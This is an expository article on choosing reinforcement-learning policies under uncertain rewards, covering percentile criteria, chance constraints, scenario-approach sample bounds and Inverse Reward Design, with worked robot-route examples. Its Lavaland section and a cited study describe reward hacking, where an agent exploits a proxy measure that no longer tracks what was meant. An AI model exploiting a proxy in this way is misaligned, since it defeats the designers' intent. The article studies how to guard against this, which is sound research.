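# Optimizing against the worst of a sample of reward functions: scenario guarantees, chance constraints and reward-model ensembles

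## Choosing a policy when the reward function is uncertain

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to everything an agent can do, and the agent looks for the behaviour with the largest total. Designers who write this function by hand leave things out, and when they infer it from human behaviour or judgements instead, the data usually fit many functions about equally well. An agent that optimizes only one of these functions can do badly under the others. One remedy is to draw a finite number of candidate reward functions at random and choose the behaviour whose worst score among them is highest. The scenario approach, a theory from robust optimization (the study of decisions that have to hold up when their inputs are uncertain), bounds the probability that one more candidate, drawn in the same way, would score the chosen behaviour below that worst score. Developers of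 language models do something similar when they train several reward models on human preference data and optimize the lowest of their scores, but it is not obvious that the same guarantee applies there.

### Policies, returns and feature counts

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state-action pair. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Its return is its expected total reward under a given reward function. When the process has no fixed end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 keeps the total finite by multiplying the reward at step t by γ to the power t.

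Suppose the transition probabilities are known and only the reward is in doubt. Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, study this case, and they start from a fact that makes it much easier than it looks. Let $x_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, on average. Then

$$\text{return}(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}x_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a),\qquad x_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

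(They also multiply by 1−γ so that the frequencies add up to one, which doesn't change how policies compare.) The frequencies depend on the policy and the transitions, but not on the reward. So for a fixed policy the return is linear in the reward function. Doubling every reward doubles the return, and averaging two reward functions averages their returns.

The frequencies satisfy linear constraints. Discounted visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus discounted arrivals, and no frequency can be negative. Any set of numbers that meets these constraints corresponds to a policy. Dividing the frequency of each action in a state by the total for that state gives the probability that the policy takes that action there. When the reward is known, finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard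 software solves quickly.

A further reduction follows when the reward is a weighted sum of k features, $R(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(s,a)$, where a feature might be the distance covered or the number of vases broken and the weights $w_i$ express how much each one matters. Substituting this into the formula for the return and changing the order of the sums gives

$$\text{return}(\pi,w)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,\mu_i(\pi),\qquad \mu_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x_\pi(s,a)\,\varphi_i(s,a).$$

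The numbers $\mu_i(\pi)$ are the policy's expected feature counts. A world with 10,000 states and four actions has 40,000 visit frequencies, but if five features determine the reward, five expected counts are enough to compute a policy's return for given weights. Two policies with the same counts have the same return under every weighting, so uncertainty about the weights gives no reason to prefer one. The achievable count vectors also form a convex set. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between two policies has expected counts halfway between theirs.

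### A posterior over rewards

A reward hypothesis is a reward function that might be the true one. Bayesian inference assigns each hypothesis a prior, its probability before any data, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis were true. Rescaling these products to sum to one gives the posterior.

The data are usually demonstrations or preferences. Inferring a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning, and a common likelihood assumes that a person takes better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes makes mistakes. With preferences, a person compares two pieces of behaviour, and the likelihood typically makes the chance of preferring one of them rise with the difference in their rewards. Neither kind of data tends to single out one reward function. As a result, Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) note in *Risk-Averse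 MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, a policy that optimizes the reward inferred by inverse reinforcement learning may perform poorly in practice.

The discussion from here on uses one small example. A robot has to make a delivery and can take a short route over unknown terrain or a detour by road. The detour is worth 6 either way. The short route is worth 10 if the terrain is harmless and −20 if it is harmful. The posterior probability is 0.9 that the terrain is harmless and 0.1 that it is harmful. A single demonstration, in which a local guide crosses the terrain, would give this posterior if the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand and the guide would cross harmless terrain with probability 0.9 and harmful terrain with probability 0.1.

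The two features are the probability p of taking the short route and the probability 1−p of taking the detour. The return is 6+4p under the harmless hypothesis and 6−26p under the harmful one.

The 0.1 is the probability that the harmful hypothesis is true, not the fraction of crossings that go wrong. If the hypothesis is true, every crossing loses 20, and repeating the trip a thousand times does not average the loss away. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the luck of a single run in a known MDP internal uncertainty, and ignorance of which MDP the agent is in parametric uncertainty. Xu and Mannor, in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, suggest picturing many identical machines that share an unknown parameter. Each machine's return already averages over luck, so the remaining risk is that they all have the wrong parameter.

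### The percentile criterion

The simplest approach is to maximize the average return over the posterior. Because the return is linear in the reward, this is the same as solving one ordinary MDP with the average reward function. In the example, the short route averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, more than the 6 from not crossing. The robot therefore crosses, with a one-in-ten chance that crossing is a serious mistake.

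At the other extreme, the robot could maximize its return under the worst hypothesis, which makes it take the detour. That seems sensible here, but in general it gives a hypothesis with probability one in a million the same weight as one with probability one half. The worst case is also undefined for many posteriors. Chen and Bowling note in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* that a worst case makes sense only when the distribution has bounded support. If the posterior is Gaussian, any policy whose return is uncertain has a worst case of minus infinity.

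Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, worked out a criterion between these extremes. The percentile criterion picks the policy with the highest return level that it reaches under all but a fraction ε of the reward hypotheses, where probability measures the fraction:

$$\max_{\pi,\;y}\; y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_R\big[\text{return}(\pi,R)\ge y\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

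The condition on the right is a chance constraint, a requirement that may fail with probability at most ε over the uncertain quantity, here the reward function. The optimization chooses the policy and the level y together. In finance, this level is called value at risk. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) study a criterion of the same form for uncertain transitions in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*. They point out that ε = 0 gives the worst case and ε = 0.5 the median. They also note that y is a high-confidence lower bound on performance, so people who find it too low can collect more data before deploying a policy.

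One can solve the two-route example by hand, starting with ε = 0.05. The return must reach y with probability at least 0.95. The harmless hypothesis has a probability of only 0.9, so the return must reach y under both hypotheses. The best level for a given p is therefore the smaller of 6+4p and 6−26p. The smaller is 6−26p, which is largest at p = 0, so the best policy is to take the detour, with y = 6. Taking the short route with certainty would give y = −20.

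At ε = 0.2 the required probability drops to 0.8, so the policy only has to reach the level y under the harmless hypothesis. The highest level it can reach is 6 + 4p, which is largest at p = 1, so the best policy is the short route, with y = 10. The best route changes at ε = 0.1, the probability of harm, and mixing the two routes doesn't help above or below that value.

More data can also change which policy is chosen. If the robot sees a second guide cross, and the two guides decide independently given the state of the terrain, the probability of harm falls from 0.1 to about 0.012. The short route then satisfies even the stricter constraint.

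The example also shows a weakness of the percentile criterion, which ignores the size of the harm at ε = 0.2. If the −20 were −200, the criterion would still select the short route with y = 10, but that route's average return would fall to −11, so a robot that maximizes the average would take the detour. The percentile criterion is therefore not always more cautious than maximizing the average. It limits the probability of a bad outcome but not its severity, which is one reason to consider conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction ε of hypotheses.

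### Where the criterion is hard and where it is easy

The problem is easy to solve with two hypotheses and two routes. But Delage and Mannor proved that it is NP-hard for general reward distributions, so no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size unless P = NP. According to Chen and Bowling, this holds even for a small fixed number of time steps.

A chance constraint is hard to optimize because it allows a policy to fail under some hypotheses, and the choice of which ones has to be made together with the choice of policy. For example, with three equally likely hypotheses and ε = 1/3, suppose policy A has returns of 1, 1 and −1, and policy B has returns of 1, −1 and 1. Both reach the level y = 1 under two of the three hypotheses, so both satisfy the constraint. An even mixture of A and B has returns of 1, 0 and 0, so it reaches the level under only one hypothesis and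 violates the constraint. The acceptable policies therefore do not form a convex set, and methods that improve a solution step by step can get stuck at one acceptable policy when a better one exists.

When the distribution is a finite list of hypotheses, the choice of which ones to give up can be part of the optimization problem. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, do this for uncertain costs and transitions together by adding a yes-or-no variable for each possible set of parameters. When only the rewards are uncertain, setting a variable to "yes" means the policy need not reach y under that hypothesis, and the total probability of the released hypotheses may not exceed ε. This makes the problem a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The robot's policy depends on whether a hypothesis of probability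 0.1 can be released, which is allowed when ε = 0.2 but not when ε = 0.05. With 100 equally likely hypotheses and ε = 0.05, there are more than 75 million ways to choose which five to release. Solvers avoid trying them all one by one, but they are not guaranteed to finish quickly on a large problem.

Gaussian rewards are the favourable case. If the weights w have a Gaussian posterior with mean $\bar w$ and covariance matrix Σ, the return of any fixed policy, being a weighted sum of them, is Gaussian too. Its mean is $\bar w^\top\mu(\pi)$ and its standard deviation is the length of the vector $\Sigma^{1/2}\mu(\pi)$. The level that the return reaches with probability 1−ε lies a fixed number of standard deviations below the mean, so the chance constraint disappears into the objective:

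$$\max_{\pi}\;\;\bar w^\top\mu(\pi)\;-\;z_{1-\varepsilon}\,\big\lVert\Sigma^{1/2}\mu(\pi)\big\rVert_2 .$$

Here $z_{1-\varepsilon}$ is the standard normal quantile, about 1.64 for ε = 0.05 and 0.84 for ε = 0.2. Delage and Mannor showed that for Gaussian rewards and ε at most one half, the problem is a second-order cone program, which is convex and only a little harder to solve than a linear program. In effect, the agent maximizes its average return minus a penalty for how much that return varies across hypotheses.

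Ruan and colleagues warn that this needs the precise reward distribution as an input and that the formula does not hold for distributions in general. In the robot example, the short route has a mean return of 7 and a standard deviation of 9. At ε = 0.05, the Gaussian formula gives a level of about −7.8, which is far too optimistic, since the true level is −20. At ε = 0.2, it gives about −0.6, which is far too pessimistic, since the true level is 10. As a result, the formula recommends the detour at ε = 0.2, when the exact solution is the short route.

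We can drop the Gaussian assumption by requiring the constraint to hold for every distribution with the given mean and covariance. Nguyen and colleagues show that the problem remains a second-order cone program and only the multiplier changes, from the normal quantile to $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$. At ε = 0.05 the multiplier grows to about 4.4, and the level for the short route becomes −32, lower than any possible outcome in the example. The guarantee is this conservative because the mean and covariance leave out most of the information in the posterior.

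### Replacing the distribution with draws

Posteriors over rewards are seldom Gaussian and often have no usable formula. But one can normally sample from them, because standard software draws reward hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. Chen and Bowling's methods require only such samples. They observe that a fixed policy's performance on the worst of 1,000 sampled MDPs is a loose estimate of its performance near the 1/1000th percentile.

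That suggests dropping the chance constraint. Instead, we draw N reward hypotheses and maximize the level y that the policy must reach under every one of them. Since the policy may not fall short under any drawn hypothesis, the yes-or-no variables are no longer needed, and each draw adds a single linear inequality in the feature counts. But the result now depends on the luck of the draws. If none of them is the harmful hypothesis, the robot takes the short route, however small an ε its owner chose. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe an early version of the idea for uncertain transition probabilities and caution that it takes a very large number of samples to represent the posterior adequately. A policy that only has to do well under most of the posterior may need far fewer.

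## Maximizing the worst return over sampled rewards

Call N independent draws from the posterior the sampled rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$, and the optimization over them the sampled worst-case program. The minimum of N returns is not linear in the visit frequencies, so the guaranteed return enters as an extra variable t (from here on t is a return, not a time step):

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{x\ge 0,\;t}\quad & t\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,R_i(s,a)\ \ge\ t\qquad (i=1,\dots,N),\\ & \sum_{a}x(s',a)=\Pr(s_0=s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\qquad\text{for every state } s'.\end{aligned}$$

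The last line gives the balance equations that any policy's discounted visits must satisfy. The program maximizes t, which cannot exceed the lowest of the N returns, so at the solution t equals that return. The objective and constraints are linear in x and t. With 10,000 states and four actions, the program has 40,001 variables and 10,000 balance equations, and 1,000 sampled rewards add only 1,000 inequalities.

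In the two-route example, repeated draws of the same hypothesis don't change the solution. It is the detour with t = 6 if the sample includes the harmful hypothesis, and the short route with t = 10 otherwise.

The formulation goes back at least to 2003, when *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, by McMahan, Gordon and Blum, used it for a robot that has to cross a building without being seen. An opponent has hidden a sensor in one of four places, facing one of eight directions, and each of the 32 placements gives a different cost function. The robot's best plan is a random mixture of paths. The opponent's best reply puts 99% of its probability on four placements, so most of the 32 cost functions hardly affect the plan.

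Maximizing the worst return often requires a randomized policy. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with one state, two rewards and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) per step. Always taking the first action earns nothing under the second reward. Always taking the third earns 1 under both, but tossing a fair coin between the first two earns an average of 1.5 under both, which is the best possible. The example also shows why finding the right weighted average of the rewards and solving the resulting ordinary MDP isn't enough. With equal weights, that MDP has the correct value of 1.5, but always taking the first action is one of its optimal policies, and the worst return of that policy is 0.

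### One minimum per policy or one per step

The program computes a policy's expected return under each of the N sampled rewards, averaging over starting states and all other randomness, and then takes the minimum. Taking the lowest sampled reward at every step and adding up these minima is a different, harsher objective. Its advantage is that it turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP with the reward function $\min_i R_i(s,a)$, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can handle.

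To see why, let $X_i$ be the score under reward i in a randomly chosen situation. In every situation $\min_i X_i\le X_j$, whichever j we pick. Taking expectations gives $\mathbb{E}[\min_i X_i]\le\mathbb{E}[X_j]$. The left side does not depend on j, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i X_i\big]\ \le\ \min_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_j].$$

The two sides are equal only if one reward function is the lowest in every situation that can occur. The same argument shows that within one run, the sum of the per-step minima is at most the minimum of the summed rewards. Taking the minimum at each step therefore never gives a higher value than taking it once per run, which never gives a higher value than taking it once per policy, as the program does.

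The difference can reverse a choice. Suppose a language model receives one of two prompts with equal probability, and there are two sampled rewards and two policies:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, reward 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Policy A, reward 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Policy A, lower score on each response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy B, either reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A wins by 2 to 1 if we take one minimum per policy, but B wins by 1 to 0 if we take one minimum per response. If either of the two rewards is the true one, A earns 2 on average and B earns 1. A's score of 0 would be accurate only if the true reward changed from prompt to prompt and was always the one that gave A's response the lower score. If a single response worth 0 could be a disaster that no good response makes up for, then both reward functions are wrong, because a disaster should score much lower than 0.

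In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove that the per-step version, which takes the minimum state by state, solves the problem for a larger set of rewards, the smallest "rectangular" set that contains the original one. In a rectangular set, any reward that is possible in one state can occur together with any reward that is possible in another. Two sampled rewards over 100 states can produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ such combinations, and the agent prepares for all of them. Gadot and colleagues warn that this can make a self-driving car too cautious to approach its destination.

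The per-step total is still a valid lower bound on a policy's worst sampled return, but ranking policies by it can be misleading, because the bound can be tight for a mediocre policy and very loose for a good one.

### The zero point of each reward

Adding 100 to every return under one sampled reward can change which sampled reward gives the lowest return, and therefore the solution of the program. It does not change how policies rank under that reward or which policy has the highest average return over the samples.

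*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two actions whose features are $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$. Subtracting $\varphi_2$ from all features makes the second action score zero under any weights. The first action then has a negative worst case if any sampled weight vector scores it below the second, so the agent takes the second action unless the first scores higher under every sample. Subtracting $\varphi_1$ instead gives the first action the same advantage.

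The two-route robot's choice also depends on the reference point. If we measure returns relative to the detour, the short route scores +4 or −26 and the detour scores 0, so the robot takes the detour. If we measure them relative to the short route, the detour scores −4 or +26 and the short route scores 0, so the robot crosses the unknown terrain, even though the posterior and the two sampled hypotheses are the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that their posterior stays the same when every feature in the training environment shifts by a constant, so the data cannot determine the reference point and someone has to choose it on other grounds.

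Any such choice replaces the constraint for sample i by

$$\text{return}(\pi,R_i)-b_i\ \ge\ t,$$

where $b_i$ is the score of the reference point under that sample. Since $b_i$ does not depend on the policy, the program stays linear.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. Setting the initial state's reward to zero makes the agent stay where it is when the samples disagree strongly. Setting the reward of the average feature counts from training to zero makes it fall back instead on behaviour similar to its behaviour in training. The third option compares a trajectory with all the others available by subtracting $\log\int\exp(w_i^\top\varphi(\xi))\,d\xi$ from its reward, where ξ ranges over trajectories. The training counts worked best in their tests. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and expect the best choice to depend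 on the situation.

When an expert has demonstrated the task, the expert's return is a natural reference. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) solves this version for a true reward that is an unknown weighted average of several known ones. If the expert's returns are known exactly, the solution can't have a negative t, because copying the expert achieves t = 0. The learner therefore does at least as well as the expert whatever the weights are.

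Regret compares a policy's return with the most demanding reference point, the best return that any policy achieves under the sampled reward. Minimizing the largest regret δ means requiring $\max_{\pi'}\text{return}(\pi',R_i)-\text{return}(\pi,R_i)\le\delta$ for every i, so we solve N ordinary MDPs to get the reference values and then one linear program. In the two-route example, the best returns are 10 if the terrain is harmless and 6 if it is harmful. A robot that takes the short route with probability p has regret 4−4p in the first case and 26p in the second. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 2/15, where the regret is about 3.5. The robot's worst return is then about 2.5, compared with 6 if it always stays on the road, but always staying on the road has a regret of 4 if the terrain is harmless.

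Regret is much easier to handle over a finite sample of rewards than over an infinite set. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, minimize the largest regret over all rewards within given bounds, which requires a mixed-integer program to find each new constraint. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that the largest regret over all rewards consistent with a set of demonstrations is infinite for every policy unless one first restricts the rewards to a bounded set, and it is unclear what bias the choice of set introduces. The largest regret over N samples is always finite, but the prior then replaces the bounded set, and its choice needs just as much justification.

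Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because it penalizes a policy under a reward function only when another policy would have done better under the same function. On 20 random MDPs where they knew the true reward function, policies chosen by regret lost far less of the achievable return than policies chosen by worst return. The uncertainty in those tests was again rectangular, meaning each individual reward could vary within its own interval independently of the rest. The worst case therefore put every reward at its lower bound, which is when the worst-return criterion is most pessimistic.

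Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, compared optimizing absolute returns with optimizing returns relative to a demonstrator's, using the same posterior over rewards. They drew 2,000 reward functions and maximized the average over the worst 5% of them instead of the single lowest return. The agent saw one demonstration, which crossed only white cells of a grid, and had to plan from a corner where the shortest way out led through red cells. With absolute returns, it took a shortcut through a red cell, because some samples penalized white cells nearly as much as red ones, which made a long walk over white cells bad too. With relative returns, it avoided red cells altogether. The demonstrator had also crossed white cells, so the penalty for white mostly cancelled, while the penalty for red did not.

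None of these reference points fixes the scale. Doubling a sampled reward doubles its regret, so a reward in larger units can dominate the program. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a reference policy to set both the reference point and the scale. They consider every reward that has a given correlation with a known proxy reward on the states and actions the reference policy visits, and they give all these rewards the same mean and variance there. Maximizing the worst case then amounts to maximizing the proxy minus a penalty for visiting states and actions at different frequencies than the reference policy does. The normalization does not constrain rewards on state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, so the worst reward there can be arbitrarily low.

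### Inverse Reward Design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed their planner for cases where a reward designer overlooks something the robot will encounter. For example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and she writes a reward function that works well on maps of grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered. An agent that takes her reward function literally may drive straight through it.

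Their proposal is to treat the reward function Alice wrote, the proxy, as evidence about the one she meant. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour, by the true reward, in the training environment. Let $\tilde\mu$ be the feature counts of the behaviour that the proxy weights $\tilde w$ produce there. The posterior over the true weights w is

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp\!\big(\kappa\,w^\top\tilde\mu\big)}{Z(w)}\;P(w),$$

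where κ expresses how good a designer Alice is and Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the proxies she might have written. The training maps contain no lava, so the lava count is zero for every proxy. The weight on lava then drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and the data say nothing about it beyond the prior. The robot has learned that grass is bad and also that it knows nothing about lava.

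Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by either summing over a random sample of proxies or replacing the sum with an integral over trajectories. The second method treats the proxy as κ demonstrations from Alice with feature counts $\tilde\mu$ and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

They tested the idea in a gridworld named Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava. In one version, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava. In another, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but on lava one gave the reading for grass and the other gave the reading for the target. This imitates reward hacking, where an agent exploits a measure that no longer tracks what it was meant to track. Two harder versions replaced the terrain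 indicators with 50 noisy numbers per cell. In one, Alice fitted a linear reward to 1,000 raw readings. In the other, she trained a classifier for dirt, grass and target and assigned rewards to its output.

The robot that planned cautiously over the posterior entered lava much less often than the literal robot in both versions with indicators, and results with raw readings were similar. The classifier version was harder for every method. A classifier with only three terrain classes must label lava as one of them, and when it labels lava as a target, much of the evidence that the cell is unusual is lost before the robot reasons about rewards.

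For the cautious planning itself, the paper's appendix gives two rules. Both start from weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$ sampled from the posterior:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_i\ w_i^\top\varphi(\xi)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\ \sum_{s\in\xi}\ \min_i\ w_i^\top\varphi(s).$$

The rule on the left takes one minimum for the whole trajectory, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest solving it with the linear program of Syed and colleagues. The rule on the right takes a separate minimum in each state. They note that it is more conservative, and they also found it "substantially more robust". In a preliminary comparison, the choice between the two rules mattered more than the choice of reference point.

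They hypothesize that this happens because the sample represents the posterior imperfectly. With a minimum in every state, each dangerous terrain is penalized if any one sample penalizes it, but with one minimum per trajectory, a single sample has to contain the worst case for every terrain. As a rough illustration, suppose there are five unfamiliar terrains and each sampled reward penalizes each of them independently with probability one half. With ten samples, the chance that every terrain is penalized by at least one sample is about 99.5%. The chance that some sample penalizes all five, so that a route through all of them gets its full penalty, is about 27%.

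This finding is compatible with the objection that the per-step minimum is too harsh. In the calculation, a reward that penalizes all five terrains is possible under the posterior, but ten draws are likely to miss it. Combining the samples state by state makes up for that omission. In the example with two prompts, no hypothesis is low on both of A's responses, so the per-step minimum guards against something that cannot happen. Drawing more samples would help the trajectory-wide rule in Lavaland, but it would never correct the per-step rule's evaluation of A. Which rule does better therefore depends on whether the sample misses plausible rewards or the hypotheses really trade off against each other.

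Lavaland also favours cautious robots, because the outcome measure is the share of runs in which the robot enters lava, and a robot that never left its starting cell would have a perfect record. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and would steer around a giant pot of gold. They expect the posterior to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer.

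Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, built such a system, with a simulated human answering questions about candidate rewards, and measured how much true reward was lost through caution. The planner used either the per-state minimum over 10 or 100 sampled rewards, or the average reward minus a multiple of its variance. A multiple of 1 gave the best results, with the smallest loss of reward and the least uncertainty about the reward. Early on, while the posterior was still wide, the cautious planners took very safe routes that earned much less. In the trajectories plotted for the minimum over 100 samples and for a variance multiple of 100, the robot tended to stay near its starting point, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". The loss disappeared once the answers had removed most of the uncertainty about the reward function.

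Brown and colleagues object to pure worst-case planning for a similar reason and argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum risks much less when it encounters an unfamiliar floor pattern.

Penalizing spread instead of taking a minimum is a common compromise. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent in a small grid is mainly uncertain about the reward of one tile, which has a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After inference from demonstrations, planning on the posterior mean sends the agent through the tile, with an estimated value of 8.0 against 5.2 for going around. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the estimate for crossing the tile to 2.7, so the agent goes around. But possible gains increase the standard deviation just as possible losses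 do. A tile worth either 0 or 10 with equal probability has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so this rule would score it at −5, below a tile that is certainly worth 0. Using the worst sampled reward would score it at 0 or higher.

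## How many sampled rewards certify a policy

Solving the sampled worst-case program gives a policy π and a return t that π reaches under all N sampled rewards. The posterior also contains rewards that nobody drew, and π may fall short of t under some of them. The violation probability is the chance that a newly drawn reward is one of these:

$$V(\pi,t)=\Pr_R\big[\text{return}(\pi,R)<t\big].$$

If V is at most ε, the policy satisfies the chance constraint at level t. In the two-route example, V is 0.1 if the robot never draws the harmful hypothesis and 0 otherwise.

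V therefore depends on the draws, and in general no finite N guarantees that it is small. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) point out in *The scenario approach for systems and control design* that one could even draw the same scenario N times. So a certificate needs two probabilities. The tolerance ε limits V, and the confidence parameter β limits the probability that unrepresentative draws make V exceed ε.

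### A policy fixed in advance

The easiest case is a policy that someone chose before drawing any rewards. Only t then comes from the sample, as the lowest of the N returns. Suppose the policy's return varies continuously across hypotheses, and let y be the level it falls below with probability exactly ε. V exceeds ε only if all N sampled returns lie above y, which happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Requiring this to be at most β gives

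$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)},$$

a formula that Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized methods for design of uncertain systems*, state for any fixed design. For ε = β = 0.05, it gives 59 draws.

Calafiore (2026) derives the full distribution of V in this case in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, and its mean is 1/(N+1). Chen and Bowling's remark that the worst of 1,000 sampled rewards loosely estimates the 1/1000th percentile is therefore about right on average, but V exceeds 1/1000 in 37% of samples of that size.

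Fifty-nine draws are not enough if the same draws are also used to select the policy, because the optimizer tends to pick policies that happen to do well on that sample. For a fixed list of n candidate policies, we can add up their failure probabilities, which gives at most $n(1-\varepsilon)^N$. This bound requires 72 draws for two candidates and 194 for 1,000. The sampled worst-case program optimizes over a continuum of randomized policies, where we can't use this sum, so the scenario approach uses convexity instead.

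### The 2008 theorem

Let d be the number of free decision variables in the program, counting t as one. The standard result dates from 2008, when Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that

$$\Pr\big[V>\varepsilon\big]\ \le\ \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i},$$

where the probability on the left is over the N draws. The right-hand side is the probability that fewer than d of N independent events occur when each has probability ε. For d = 1, it reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, as for a fixed policy. To use the theorem, one picks ε and β and finds the smallest N that brings the sum down to β. With both at 0.05, N is 93 for d = 2, 124 for d = 3 and 336 for d = 11.

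The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The draws are independent and come from the distribution that defines V. Many posterior samplers produce each draw by a small change to the previous one, and N correlated draws of this kind can be worth far fewer independent ones. If the posterior itself is wrong, the certificate holds only for the wrong posterior.
- The solutions that any one sample allows form a convex set. Here each sampled reward adds a linear inequality in the visit frequencies and t, so this holds. It generally fails if the decision variables are the weights of a neural network policy.
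- Every program of this kind has a solution, and its feasible region has a non-empty interior. In a finite discounted MDP, any policy is feasible with a low enough t, and the best t is finite. The interior condition applies after using the balance equations to eliminate variables.
- The solution is unique, or a fixed rule picks one of the tied solutions.

Ties are common in MDPs, so the last assumption matters in practice. Campi and Garatti pick the tied solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) allows ties to be broken by minimizing any list of convex functions, one after another, until a single solution remains. But the rule has to be fixed before the draws. It can't be to pick the tied policy with the highest average return over the samples, because then removing any sample could change the policy, and the proof would no longer work.

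The bound holds whatever the shape of the posterior, which is why Calafiore (2016), in *Foundations and Recent Developments in Scenario Optimization*, calls it universal. N depends only on ε, β and the number of free variables in the policy problem, even if each reward hypothesis is a neural network with a million weights.

### Why only d samples matter

A support constraint is a sampled reward whose removal would change the solution. If the robot in the two-route example draws the harmful hypothesis exactly once, that draw is a support constraint, because without it the robot would take the short route. Removing a harmless draw leaves the robot on the detour with t = 6, so the harmless draws are not support constraints.

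A convex program with d variables has at most d support constraints, however many samples it contains. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, trace this to Radon's theorem, the result that any d+1 points in d−1 dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap.

Suppose there were d+1 support constraints, and assume for simplicity that the solution is unique. Dropping constraint k allows a better solution $z_k$, which satisfies all the other constraints. We can move each $z_k$ in a straight line towards the original solution until all d+1 points have the same objective value, still slightly better than the original. By convexity, each moved point still satisfies every constraint except possibly its own. Fixing the objective value removes one dimension, so the d+1 points lie in a space of d−1 dimensions and Radon's theorem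 applies.

A point in the overlap of the two hulls is an average of points in each group. An average of either group's points satisfies every constraint belonging to the other group, so this point satisfies all the constraints. It also has a better objective value than the optimum, which is impossible.

For a policy, this means that at most d of the sampled rewards determine what the agent does. The other N−d or more have no effect on the solution, so they resemble fresh test cases that the policy has passed. Unlike fresh test cases, they can be identified only after solving the program, and the proofs have to account for that.

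### The average violation

The simplest proof of this kind bounds the average of V. Draw N+1 rewards, set one aside at random and solve the program with the other N. If the solution reaches t under the reward set aside, adding that reward back would not change anything. So the policy can fall short only if the reward set aside is a support constraint of the program with all N+1 rewards. At most d of the N+1 are, and each was equally likely to be the one set aside. Hence

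$$\mathbb{E}[V]\ \le\ \frac{d}{N+1}.$$

With d = 2 and 93 draws, for example, the average violation probability is at most 2/94, or about 0.021. Calafiore and Campi proved the bound this way. Calafiore shows that the argument requires only exchangeability, meaning that reordering the draws does not change their joint distribution. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, but correlated draws from a sampler usually aren't exchangeable either.

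An average of 0.021 is compatible with an occasional sample for which V is 0.3. To get a statement about individual samples, Calafiore and Campi used Markov's inequality: a non-negative quantity with average a exceeds ε with probability at most a/ε. This gives β ≥ d/(ε(N+1)), or

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{d}{\varepsilon\beta}-1.$$

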